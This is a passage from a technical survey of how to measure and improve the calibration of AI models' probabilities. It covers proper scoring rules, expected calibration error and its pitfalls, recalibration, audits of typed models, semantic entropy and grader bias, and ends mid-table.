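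A common alternative is to train only on the choices that turned out right, but this makes the model overconfident. Suppose a model samples diagnoses A, B and C with their true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It correctly diagnoses A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of patients, B in 9% and C in 4%. A model trained on these correct diagnoses learns probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%, the same as sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.5.

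Yuan's method keeps the failures and applies a direct loss, (cₐ − pₐ)², to the chosen option only. Among the patients for whom the model chose B, B is right 30% of the time, so the average loss is lowest when p_B is 0.3. The same holds for every option the model sometimes chooses. A developer can therefore train the probabilities without a sampled reward, even with partial feedback.

Yuan tested this on customer messages to a bank, each with ten possible topics, and on texts labelled by emotion. The starting model chose uniformly at random 10% of the time, so that every option had some chance, and otherwise sampled from its own probabilities. The table shows the results after 5,000 choices.

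| Training | Accuracy, banking | ECE, banking | Accuracy, emotion | ECE, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.063 | 54.0% | 0.251 |
| Temperature only | 85.1% | 0.020 | 54.0% | 0.024 |
| Successful choices only | 90.5% | 0.078 | 61.5% | 0.256 |
| Loss on every chosen option | 93.1% | 0.025 | 82.7% | 0.046 |
| Right answer always known | 94.6% | 0.022 | 87.1% | 0.041 |

Keeping the failures in the training data made the model more accurate and better calibrated than training only on successes. If the bank's software acted alone only when confidence was at least 0.95, the model trained only on successes would handle 92% of the messages and get about 6% of those wrong. Yuan's model would handle 74% and get 1.4% of those wrong. Reinforcement learning with the reward cₐ − pₐ was about as accurate as the direct loss on the banking data.

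These results come from simulated feedback, in which a program looked up the right answer and reported only whether the choice matched it. Real feedback is less reliable, because a customer may give up instead of complaining. When Yuan reversed 20% of the outcomes at random, the ECE on the banking data rose to 0.164. If the share f of reversed outcomes is known, replacing the reported probability p with (p − f)/(1 − 2f) undoes the distortion on average. With f = 0.2, a reported 0.74 becomes 0.90. This correction lowered the ECE to 0.051, but few businesses know how often their feedback is wrong.

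### Can one model be calibrated for every user?

Jev gives the same answer to the same request, whoever sends it. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that its probabilities therefore can't be calibrated for every user. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mixtures of email, so 70% of the messages that Jev scores at 0.7 may be spam at one company and 50% at the other.

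The mix of cases can matter in two ways. First, a change in the mix can make a model miscalibrated if it ignores relevant evidence. The model that ignores the blood test and gives A a probability of 0.5 is calibrated at a hospital where half the patients test positive. At a hospital where 80% do, A's frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the forecast is too low. A model that uses the test would stay calibrated at both hospitals, as long as a given result implies the same probability of A at each.

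Giving up free text doesn't help when the same evidence implies different probabilities in different places. If C is three times as common at a second hospital and each disease causes the same symptoms as before, the probabilities for patients with the same symptoms change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.36, 0.21, 0.43). No model can be right at both hospitals unless the request contains some information about the patient's location. A user could add the local frequencies to the request, but Molas cites a report that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads, so stating the frequencies may not be enough.

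Molas suggests treating Jev's numbers as scores and recalibrating them on a few hundred local examples with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept that convert a score into a probability. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it gave a confidence of 1.0, but on only 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting one temperature on just 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

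But a temperature never changes the order of the options, so it couldn't move C ahead of A at the second hospital. Changing the order requires a separate adjustment for each disease, and 50 examples are too few to estimate one for each of the 77 categories in Islam's test. A supplier can't promise calibration on data it has never seen, but local recalibration takes little enough work that this is a poor reason to reject such models, provided the user has labelled cases and repeats the check when the mix changes.

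### Answers that nobody listed

The probabilities on a closed list add up to one even if the right answer isn't on it. Suppose the probabilities for a patient are 0.20 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.60 for a fourth disease, D. A model offered only A, B and C would divide their probabilities by their total of 0.40 and report 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The doctor would see the same numbers as for the original patients and couldn't tell from them that D was likely.

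Adding "none of these" to the list lets the model give the missing answers a probability of 0.60, though it still can't name D. The probability of this option depends heavily on how complete the user's lists usually are. Antunes and colleagues therefore adjust the option's odds when they know how often it is right in practice. If "none of these" was right in 10% of the calibration cases but is right in 30% of real ones, its odds should be multiplied by 3.9, which raises a probability of 0.20 to 0.49.

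When several answers can be right, as with the blood count and the urinalysis, separate yes/no questions work better than asking the model to choose one. But someone still has to think of each test before the model can assess it.

Giving up free text also means giving up written reasoning. TypeSafe AI recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and suggests splitting harder ones into parts. Gan and colleagues tested Jev on chains of statements in which each speaker says whether the previous one lies. It was always right with one step, right 62.5% of the time with three, and no better than chance from six steps on. A language model could work through the chain in writing. It could also propose diagnoses for a typed model to assess, but the typed model would still give no probability to any diagnosis the language model missed.

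## How is calibration measured for yes/no, multiple-choice, ordered and numerical outputs?

How to check a typed model's calibration depends on the kind of answer. A diagnosis is either right or wrong, but an urgency rating can be off by one level or three, and a predicted recovery time can be off by an hour or a month.

### Yes/no answers

A reliability diagram groups answers by their predicted probability of "yes" and plots how often "yes" was right in each group. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. This variation is large in small groups. With 25 answers and a true frequency of 70%, the point could easily land between 52% and 88%. A useful diagram therefore shows how many answers each point represents.

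Some diagrams plot the model's confidence in its preferred answer instead, which can hide errors. Suppose a model judges whether a blood count is appropriate for 200 patients. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for 100 of them, and the test is appropriate for 60. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for the other 100, and the test is appropriate for 20. The model's probability of "yes" is 10 percentage points too high in both groups. But its confidence in its preferred answer is always 0.7, and that answer is right for 60 patients in the first group and 80 in the second, or 70% overall, so a diagram of confidence would show perfect calibration.

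The Brier score does register the error. For yes/no answers, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 if "yes" was right and 0 otherwise. The model scores 0.21, while the correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would score 0.20. Always stating the overall frequency of 0.4 would score 0.24. (Some authors add the squared error for "no" as well, which doubles every score.)

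### Several options

With more than two options, calibration can mean three things of increasing strictness:

- Top-answer calibration: of the answers given with confidence 0.7, 70% are right.
- Per-option calibration: when the model gives disease B a probability of 0.3, B occurs 30% of the time, and likewise for every other option and probability.
- Whole-distribution calibration: among all patients with the same full set of probabilities, each disease occurs as often as its probability implies.

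The model in the opening section that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 had top-answer calibration but not per-option calibration. A model can also have both without having whole-distribution calibration. Suppose there are four possible diseases and two groups of patients of equal size.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, predicted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group 1, actual | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
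| Group 2, predicted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Group 2, actual | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The model always names A with confidence 0.4 and is right 40% of the time. Across the two groups, B has a predicted probability of 0.3 and occurs 30% of the time, and the predicted probabilities of C and D also match their frequencies exactly. But B is the most common disease in group 2, so a doctor who trusted the model would look for the wrong disease first in that group.

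Testing the calibration of the whole distribution directly takes too many questions. Even if a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible distributions over three options and 1,001 over five. A test with 1,000 five-option questions would average about one question per distribution. It is more practical to measure calibration separately in groups that matter to users, such as the two groups of patients above.

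Averaging calibration error across options can also hide a large error in the top answer when there are many options, because most of them have probabilities near zero. Suppose a model with 100 options overstates its top answer by 0.20 and understates the other 99 by a total of 0.20. The average error per option is only 0.004, even though the confidence a user sees is off by 20 percentage points.

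A number labelled "confidence" may not be a probability. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of typed models, lists three formulas in use. The first takes the largest probability, which is 0.5 when the options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Jev rescales this so that an even split counts as zero, which gives 0.25. Laya also reports a "confidence" based on entropy, which would be 0.06 here. Only the largest probability should match the share of right answers, so a calibration test on either of the other numbers would find errors even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

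### Ordered levels

Suppose a model rates a patient's urgency on four levels and the right answer is level 4. The forecasts (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) both have a Brier score of 0.5 and the same logarithmic score, even though the first puts half its probability on level 3, next to the right answer, and the second puts half on level 1, the furthest from it.

The ranked probability score takes account of distance by comparing cumulative probabilities:

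RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²,

where Pₖ is the predicted probability of level k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the right answer is level k or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Level 1 or lower | Level 2 or lower | Level 3 or lower | Ranked score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each term is the Brier score for a yes/no question, such as "Is the urgency level 3 or lower?" Only the true cumulative probabilities minimize the expected value of every term, and they determine the probability of each level, so the ranked score is strictly proper. A developer can also draw an ordinary reliability diagram for the yes/no question at any cut-off that affects a decision.

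The score treats every step on the scale as equally large. If confusing levels 3 and 4 is much worse than confusing levels 1 and 2, a developer can give the third term a larger weight, and the score remains strictly proper. A forecast can also score better than another while giving the right answer less probability. If level 4 is correct, the forecast (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4) has a ranked score of 0.36, which is better than the 0.75 of (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). This seems right for urgency but would make no sense for diseases, which have no order.

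### Numbers

For a number, such as days until recovery, the sum becomes an integral. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − O(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the predicted probability of a value of x or less, and O(x) is 1 if the actual value is x or less and 0 otherwise. It equals the average distance between the model's draws and the actual value, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. This is the energy score from the section on scoring rules, with an exponent of 1, multiplied by −½.

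The second form works for a language model that only writes numbers. Suppose it gives recovery times of 5, 7 and 12 days in three samples, and the patient takes 10 days. The samples are 5, 3 and 2 days from the truth, an average of 3.33. They are 2, 5 and 7 days from one another, an average of 4.67. The estimated score is the first average minus half the second, or 3.33 − 2.33 = 1 day. If a model gives the same number in every sample, its score equals its absolute error.

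Interval coverage is easier to explain to users. If a model gives a 90% interval for each patient, about 90% of the actual recovery times should fall inside. But correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee it at others. In an earlier example, half the patients recovered in about 5 days and half in about 15, while the model predicted a single bell curve centred on 10 days. Its 90% interval runs from 1.6 to 18.4 days and contains nearly every patient. Its 50% interval runs from 6.6 to 13.4 days and contains only 6% of them. The 73% interval happens to contain 73%, so a report of that level alone would make the model look calibrated.

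A fuller check computes F at each patient's actual recovery time. For a calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here they would cluster around 0.16 and 0.84.

A forecaster can also game coverage, reaching 90% by giving a very wide interval nine times out of ten and a very narrow one the tenth time. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper score that removes this incentive by adding a penalty for misses to the interval's width. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the actual value to the nearest end of the interval.

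### What expected calibration error misses

Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin can cancel, so the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.71 and are right 81% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.79 and are right 69% of the time. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. With 20 bins, the two halves fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10.

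Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer answers in each, which biases ECE upward. Accuracy in a small bin differs from the true rate by chance, and ECE counts any difference, in either direction, as error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 300 answers, all with confidence 0.8, and these are divided at random into 15 bins of 20, the expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true error is zero. With 2,000 answers per bin, the expected ECE would be about 0.007. Equally good calibration may therefore produce a somewhat higher ECE on a small test than on a large one.

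ECE is also zero for a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, as described in the opening section. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but use the Brier and logarithmic scores to choose between methods. The models they compare estimate whether another model's answer is right. In their main comparison, the better model had both a lower ECE (0.074 against 0.141) and a lower Brier score (0.077 against 0.106).

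### Why results for different kinds shouldn't be pooled

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and 100 multiple-choice questions, always with a confidence of 0.8.

| | Stated confidence | Right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.8 | 70% | 0.10 too high |
| Multiple choice | 0.8 | 90% | 0.10 too low |
| Pooled | 0.8 | 80% | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero, but accuracy differs from the stated 80% on both kinds of question. Software that acts without human review when confidence is above 0.75 would make 50% more errors on yes/no questions than the stated confidence implies. No correction based only on the stated confidence can fix this, because any change that improves calibration on one kind of question worsens it on the other. The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of questions. With three yes/no questions for every multiple-choice question, accuracy would be 75% and the pooled ECE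 would be 0.05.

Antunes and colleagues require developers to measure, adjust and report calibration separately for each question type. A fair report should also include a proper score alongside each expected calibration error (ECE): the Brier or logarithmic score for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the ranked probability score for ordered levels, and the continuous ranked probability score for numbers. These scores have different scales (the continuous one is in days if the outcome is in days), so their average would be meaningless.

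Every figure also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the test cases with replacement and recalculates the figure each time. Questions about the same document have to be resampled together, since an error in reading the document can affect all of them.

### Two audits of typed models

In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) audited a version of Laya that its developers had trained for business decisions. The test had 400 cases about customer service, invoices, security incidents and the logs of AI agents, with five questions per case. Nandakishore first measured the model as released, then set the plan for the remaining analysis before running it.

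That analysis fitted a correction on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The last column shows the test result for the correction that the preregistered rule selected.

| Question type | Questions | Accuracy | ECE as released, all cases | ECE on test half, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 600 | 85.8% | 0.194 | 0.193 → 0.035 |
| Multiple choice | 600 | 73.3% | 0.255 | 0.238 → 0.066 |
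| Ordered levels | 800 | 72.4% | 0.199 | 0.186 → 0.063 |
| All | 2,000 | 76.7% | 0.214 | 0.204 → 0.051 |

The overall figure of 0.214 understated the problem for multiple-choice questions and did not show the direction of the errors. Laya's average confidence was only 55%, and its accuracy was higher than its confidence in every bin. Because no errors cancelled, the ECE was the same with 10, 15 or 20 bins. A report should include the direction of the errors, because an underconfident model sends too many cases to people, while an overconfident one lets too many mistakes through.

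Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve from the original probabilities to the corrected ones, was selected because it had the best logarithmic score on the cases used to fit it. On the test half, it cut the ECE by three quarters, but the average logarithmic loss rose from 0.703 to 0.774 because the curve had pushed the probabilities of some right answers close to zero. The rise could be due to chance, but a single temperature did clearly better, with an ECE of 0.037 and a loss of 0.536. Both corrections would have looked successful if measured by ECE alone.

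Fitting a separate temperature for each question type barely improved the results (ECE was 0.040 and loss was 0.535). Measuring the types separately was still worthwhile, since nobody could have known beforehand that one temperature would be enough.

For the ordered questions, the ranked score was 0.080, measured against the most likely level in the answer key. Nandakishore divides the score by the number of levels minus one, which would turn the 0.25 and 0.75 in the earlier example into 0.083 and 0.25. The answer key came from another language model, sampled three times per question, so all these results measure agreement with that model. The answer key was sometimes wrong, and in one case it missed a duplicate invoice.

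Brom tested Jev and several versions of Laya on 2,000 voice-assistant requests in Portuguese and English, each with five possible intents. Brom used half the requests to fit temperatures and the other half to report results. Jev's ECE was about 0.02 in both languages. The business version of Laya was again underconfident, and a single temperature cut its ECE in English from 0.232 to 0.022. The multilingual version was overconfident in Portuguese, and a correction in the opposite direction cut its ECE from 0.110 to 0.045. Its ECE on requests about dates and times was still 0.312 after the correction. Small groups inflate ECE, but probably not by that much.

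Temperature scaling can't correct Jev in the same way, because Jev's interface rounds probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers give one option a probability of 1.00, and no temperature can change a distribution of ones and zeros. Of the 728 Portuguese answers with a probability of 1.00, 724 were right (99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.6% to 99.9%). This result rules out an accuracy of exactly 100% but is compatible with a probability rounded up from 0.995.

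Brom gives no breakdown by yes/no, choice and ordered questions, but does compare Jev on datasets with different numbers of options.

| Question | Options | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a Portuguese voice request ask for? | 5 | 94.7% | 0.020 |
| Which category does a news headline belong to? | 5 | 81.7% | 0.076 |
| Is a Portuguese news text fake? | 2 | 71.6% | 0.087 |
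| How did fact-checkers rate a political claim? | 6 | 31.9% | 0.162 |
| Is a financial tweet positive, negative or neutral? | 3 | 72.8% | 0.171 |

The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so these results can't show how the number of options affects calibration, but they do show that an ECE of 0.02 on one task is a poor predictor of ECE on another. Laya's ECE was at most 0.048 on each of the four added datasets after a temperature was fitted to labelled examples from that dataset.

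The political claims show why that low figure isn't enough. Without further training, Laya had an ECE of 0.030 on them but an accuracy of 28.2%, slightly below the 28.5% from always answering "false". Jev was somewhat more accurate but much worse calibrated. Accuracy and ECE count a near miss as completely wrong, so a ranked score would have been informative for these ratings, which are ordered from false to true.

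A low ECE also doesn't guarantee the accuracy of answers above a threshold. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 across 52 language versions of the voice-assistant test. Brom used the English version to choose a threshold above which at least 95% of answers should be right. The same threshold met that target in only 8 of the other 51 versions. In English, nearly every answer passed the threshold and 96.2% of those were right, so accuracy had to fall by only a little over one percentage point to miss the target.

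## How is calibration measured when outputs are free text?

Suppose a model writes a one-page report on each patient instead of choosing from a list of diseases. Checking calibration means collecting many outputs with the same probability and counting how many were right. Free text makes this difficult because nearly every report is unique, its probability is tiny and depends heavily on its length, and it is usually right on some points and wrong on others. (BrierLM, described earlier, avoids the problem by scoring at most four tokens at a time, which is too short for most answers.)

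Researchers reduce each text to something they can score, such as its meaning, its usefulness, the forecast a reader makes from it, or its resemblance to human writing.

### Grouping replies by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A program samples several replies to a question, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i. Two replies go in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A language model usually judges entailment.

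Suppose we ask a model ten times what is causing a patient's fever and abdominal pain. Five replies name appendicitis, three a kidney stone and two a urinary infection. All ten are worded differently, and two of the appendicitis replies add that the appendix has burst. The entropy of the replies depends on how finely the program groups them.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
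| By exact wording | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |
| By diagnosis, with burst appendix separate | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1.37 | 0.3 |
| By diagnosis | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Appendix or urinary tract | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Two-way entailment gives the second grouping, because a burst appendix implies appendicitis but appendicitis doesn't imply a burst appendix. That distinction may matter to a surgeon but not to someone choosing a hospital department. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of this kind, in which a model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

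The judgments can also be inconsistent. A language model may label replies 1 and 2 as matching, and replies 2 and 3 as matching, but not replies 1 and 3. The groups then depend on the order in which the program compares the replies, or on some other rule for resolving the conflict.

A small sample also limits the entropy estimate. When a program estimates probabilities by counting replies, the estimated entropy from ten replies can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But if a model gives each of 365 days the same probability of being a stranger's birthday, the true entropy is ln 365, or 5.90 nats.

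Nakkiran and colleagues used the largest group's share as the confidence, which can be compared directly with accuracy, unlike entropy, which isn't a probability of being right. The grouping rule has to match the grading rule. If the program separates burst from unburst appendicitis but the grader accepts either, a model that is right half the time could have a confidence of 0.3 and look underconfident.

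### What semantic entropy detects

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to find confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets gave the right variant in some samples and a wrong one in others. They tested 30 combinations of model and dataset, with ten samples per question. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one (0.5 for guessing). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

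Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

Long texts are first split into separate claims, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, divided the biographies into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions identified false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. This method scores each claim separately, so it gives no probability that the whole biography is right.

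Later tests are less favourable to semantic entropy. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, a measure based on one greedy output did slightly better. Their results also depended heavily on how answers were graded. For short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, the counting version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.804 when answers were graded by overlap with a reference answer, but 0.719 when another language model graded the same answers. That difference is about six times the average gap between semantic entropy and the greedy-output measure.

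### When the judge is wrong

Random grading errors make every method look worse. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader reverses a share p of its verdicts at random, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

Errors in grading free-text answers lower the measured AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If half the answers are right and the grader misjudges 10% of answers at random, an AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If 90% of the answers are right, the same error rate lowers it to 0.65, because half of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

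Random grading errors also distort measured calibration. Suppose a model's answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A grader that gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong will mark 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of those answers right, so the model will look overconfident by 0.08.

A more serious problem arises when the grader and the uncertainty measure share a bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied one such bias, answer length. Long answers have low probabilities, so probability-based measures treat them as uncertain. They also get low marks on a common word-overlap score, because most of their words don't appear in the short reference. The measure then seems to predict errors that are actually grading mistakes.

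Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures under seven graders, using four models and four datasets. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as more elaborate methods under several word-overlap graders, but came last when language models did the grading. Language-model graders agreed best with people on 450 answers, each labelled by four annotators. Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model graders, but warn against using the same model both as the grader and as part of the uncertainty measure. Semantic entropy carries this risk whenever the same model groups the answers and grades them.

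Researchers can also make a favoured method look good through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked in the top three, first by averaging over several language-model graders and then by using, for each method, the grader that gave it the best results.

| Method | Top three, average of graders | Top three, most flattering grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
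| Probability of the greedy output | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

When the graders' scores were averaged, semantic entropy did better than the single greedy output. Aichberger and colleagues found the opposite, though the two papers share several authors. The two methods seem too close to rank.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately with several graders and prompts, then averaging the results. With four graders, this roughly halves the random variation in the estimate. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer exactly, which avoids this bias.

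### Expected and achieved usefulness

A long text is rarely just right or wrong, so Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, score its usefulness instead, with the same u(h, y) that an earlier section used to choose an output. The chosen output's expected usefulness is its average score against the model's own samples, and its achieved usefulness is its score against a real reference.

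Suppose a model summarizes patients' records, and we measure usefulness by comparing two summaries and taking the share of ten key facts on which they agree. For one group of patients, the chosen summary agrees with the model's other samples on eight facts on average, but with a doctor's summary on only six. Expected usefulness is 0.8 and achieved usefulness is 0.6, so the model is overconfident by 0.2.

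To measure calibration, Wang and Holmes group outputs by expected usefulness and average the gaps between expected and actual usefulness across the groups, as the expected calibration error (ECE) does for confidence and accuracy. The two errors are the same if usefulness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An uninformative model can get a perfect result under either measure.

Scoring replies by usefulness avoids a weakness of grouping them by meaning. Suppose a model is sure of an answer and knows ten good reasons for it, but mentions different ones each time. Few of its replies entail one another, so semantic entropy is high. If the usefulness score doesn't depend on which reasons are given, all the replies get the maximum score.

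A calibration score for free text has to ignore style. If a chat model always opens with the same polite phrases, its replies will share many words with one another and few with a terse reference answer. A word-overlap score will then make the model look overconfident even if every fact is right.

Wang and Holmes tested the method on five question-answering datasets, using GPT-4o mini to rate how well two answers agreed. Instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-70B's calibration only a little worse, except on TruthfulQA. An earlier study of token probabilities found that ECE rose by 0.1 to 0.2. The two studies used different models, so the difference between their results may not be due only to how they measured calibration. The method generally gave a lower calibration error than asking models for their confidence, except on TruthfulQA.

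The paper also tests translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, measuring usefulness by shared characters and words. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.303. The paper gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but all are 0.104 or lower. These models are now old, but the results show that calibration can differ greatly between systems on the same task.

### Rank-calibration

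Some uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, have no natural scale that can be compared with accuracy or usefulness. Rank-calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires only that less uncertain outputs be better on average. The table compares two models whose outputs fall equally often into three groups.

| Expected usefulness | Achieved, model 1 | Achieved, model 2 |
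|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Model 1 is rank-calibrated despite its large errors, because its achieved usefulness falls whenever its expected usefulness falls. Model 2 is not rank-calibrated, because its best outputs are in the middle group. Wang and Holmes point out that a rank-calibrated model can be overconfident or underconfident by any amount.

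Ranking cases correctly by uncertainty is enough to send the least certain ones to a person, but not to make a decision that depends on a probability threshold.

Rank-calibration also differs from the AUROC. If a measure splits answers into two equal groups, one 51% right and the other 49% right, it is perfectly rank-calibrated. Its AUROC is only 0.51, because it hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

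### What a reader would predict

The methods so far use variation between samples, but most users read only one text. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the reader's calibration. A person reads a paragraph by the model, receives a question on the same topic, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The model counts as calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. The probabilities are an ordinary forecast, so any proper scoring rule can score them.

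Band and colleagues used the logarithmic score as a training reward. If a report asserts only diagnosis A, a reader who believes it assigns zero probability to B and C, and the score is minus infinity if the patient has either one.

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, was trained in two stages. In the first, it wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and another language model combined them into one paragraph with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the combined version might express 90% confidence in it. Llama then trained on these combined paragraphs.

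The second stage was reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. One network extracted the possible answers from a paragraph and another gave each a probability. These probabilities didn't have to add up to one, so the model could have raised its reward by inflating all of them. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted λ times the distance between the total and one from the reward. Inflating every probability by a small fraction ε raises the logarithmic score by at most ε but raises the penalty by λε, so any λ above 1 removes the incentive.

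The table compares this model with one trained by reinforcement learning to state correct facts, and with the model after the first stage only. Each cell gives accuracy, then the reader's ECE. Training used only TriviaQA questions.

| Test | Trained for facts | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
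| Science exam questions, simulated readers | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated readers | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Claims in biographies, graded by a language model | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The model trained for facts has an ECE equal to its error rate in every row, as it would if readers were certain of everything it wrote. Band and colleagues had told readers to ignore their own knowledge, so a text that expressed no doubt could hardly do better. Comparing the two stages is more informative. The proper scoring rule improved calibration on every test, but calibration remained poor on the biomedical questions and the biographies. Some of the higher accuracy on biographies may come from vaguer claims, which are more often true.

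Prompting also produced this result. GPT-4 reached an ECE of 0.12 on TriviaQA when its prompt included eight example paragraphs with statements of confidence. On the biomedical questions, it did better than the trained Llama model (0.28 against 0.34).

Whether a model counts as calibrated can depend on who reads its text. If one reader takes "fairly sure" to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 60%, the same text can't make both readers calibrated. Band and colleagues' model often wrote explicit percentages, which avoids most of this ambiguity. RLCR, a later method, avoids it entirely by scoring the stated number, but only for one short answer.

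### Matching the variety of human answers

Many prompts have no right answer. If someone asks for the opening line of a story, it is natural to compare the model's lines with those that many people would write. Skobelev and colleagues measured whether a model repeats itself as often as people repeat one another. A model can match people on this measure and still give different answers from theirs, so a fuller test also compares the answers themselves.

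Suppose people asked for a rainy-day activity choose reading, a film or baking with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while a model gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two people differ 62% of the time, and so do two answers from the model. But a person and the model differ 71% of the time. The total mismatch is

2 × 0.71 − 0.62 − 0.62 = 0.18,

which is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. It would be zero if they were the same. For longer texts, a measure of difference in meaning or style can replace the yes/no comparison. This is the energy score from the section on scoring rules, with the variation among people subtracted.

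Measuring the mismatch between a model's distribution of answers and the human distribution requires at least two human answers to each prompt, and many more for a reliable result on any single prompt. One answer per prompt is enough to rank two models over a large test, because the variation among people is the same for both, but it isn't enough to measure how close the better model is to the human distribution.

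Comparing only overall statistics, as Eikema and Aziz did with lengths and word frequencies, is easier but is a weaker test of calibration, because a model could match those statistics while its outputs vary too much on easy sentences and too little on hard ones.

The result also depends on which people answered, and a model that matches them will repeat their mistakes.

### Why the tests can disagree

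Suppose that, for a group of patients, the true probabilities of diagnoses A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One model always replies "A, with 50% probability". Another replies "It is A" in 50% of its samples, "It is B" in 30% and "It is C" in 20%. In this example, readers believe whatever they read. Ten doctors asked for a single diagnosis would all name A, the most probable diagnosis.

| Test | Always "A, with 50% probability" | Asserts A, B or C at random |
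|---|---|---|
| Largest group's share, and its accuracy | 1.0 and 0.5: fails | 0.5 and 0.5: passes |
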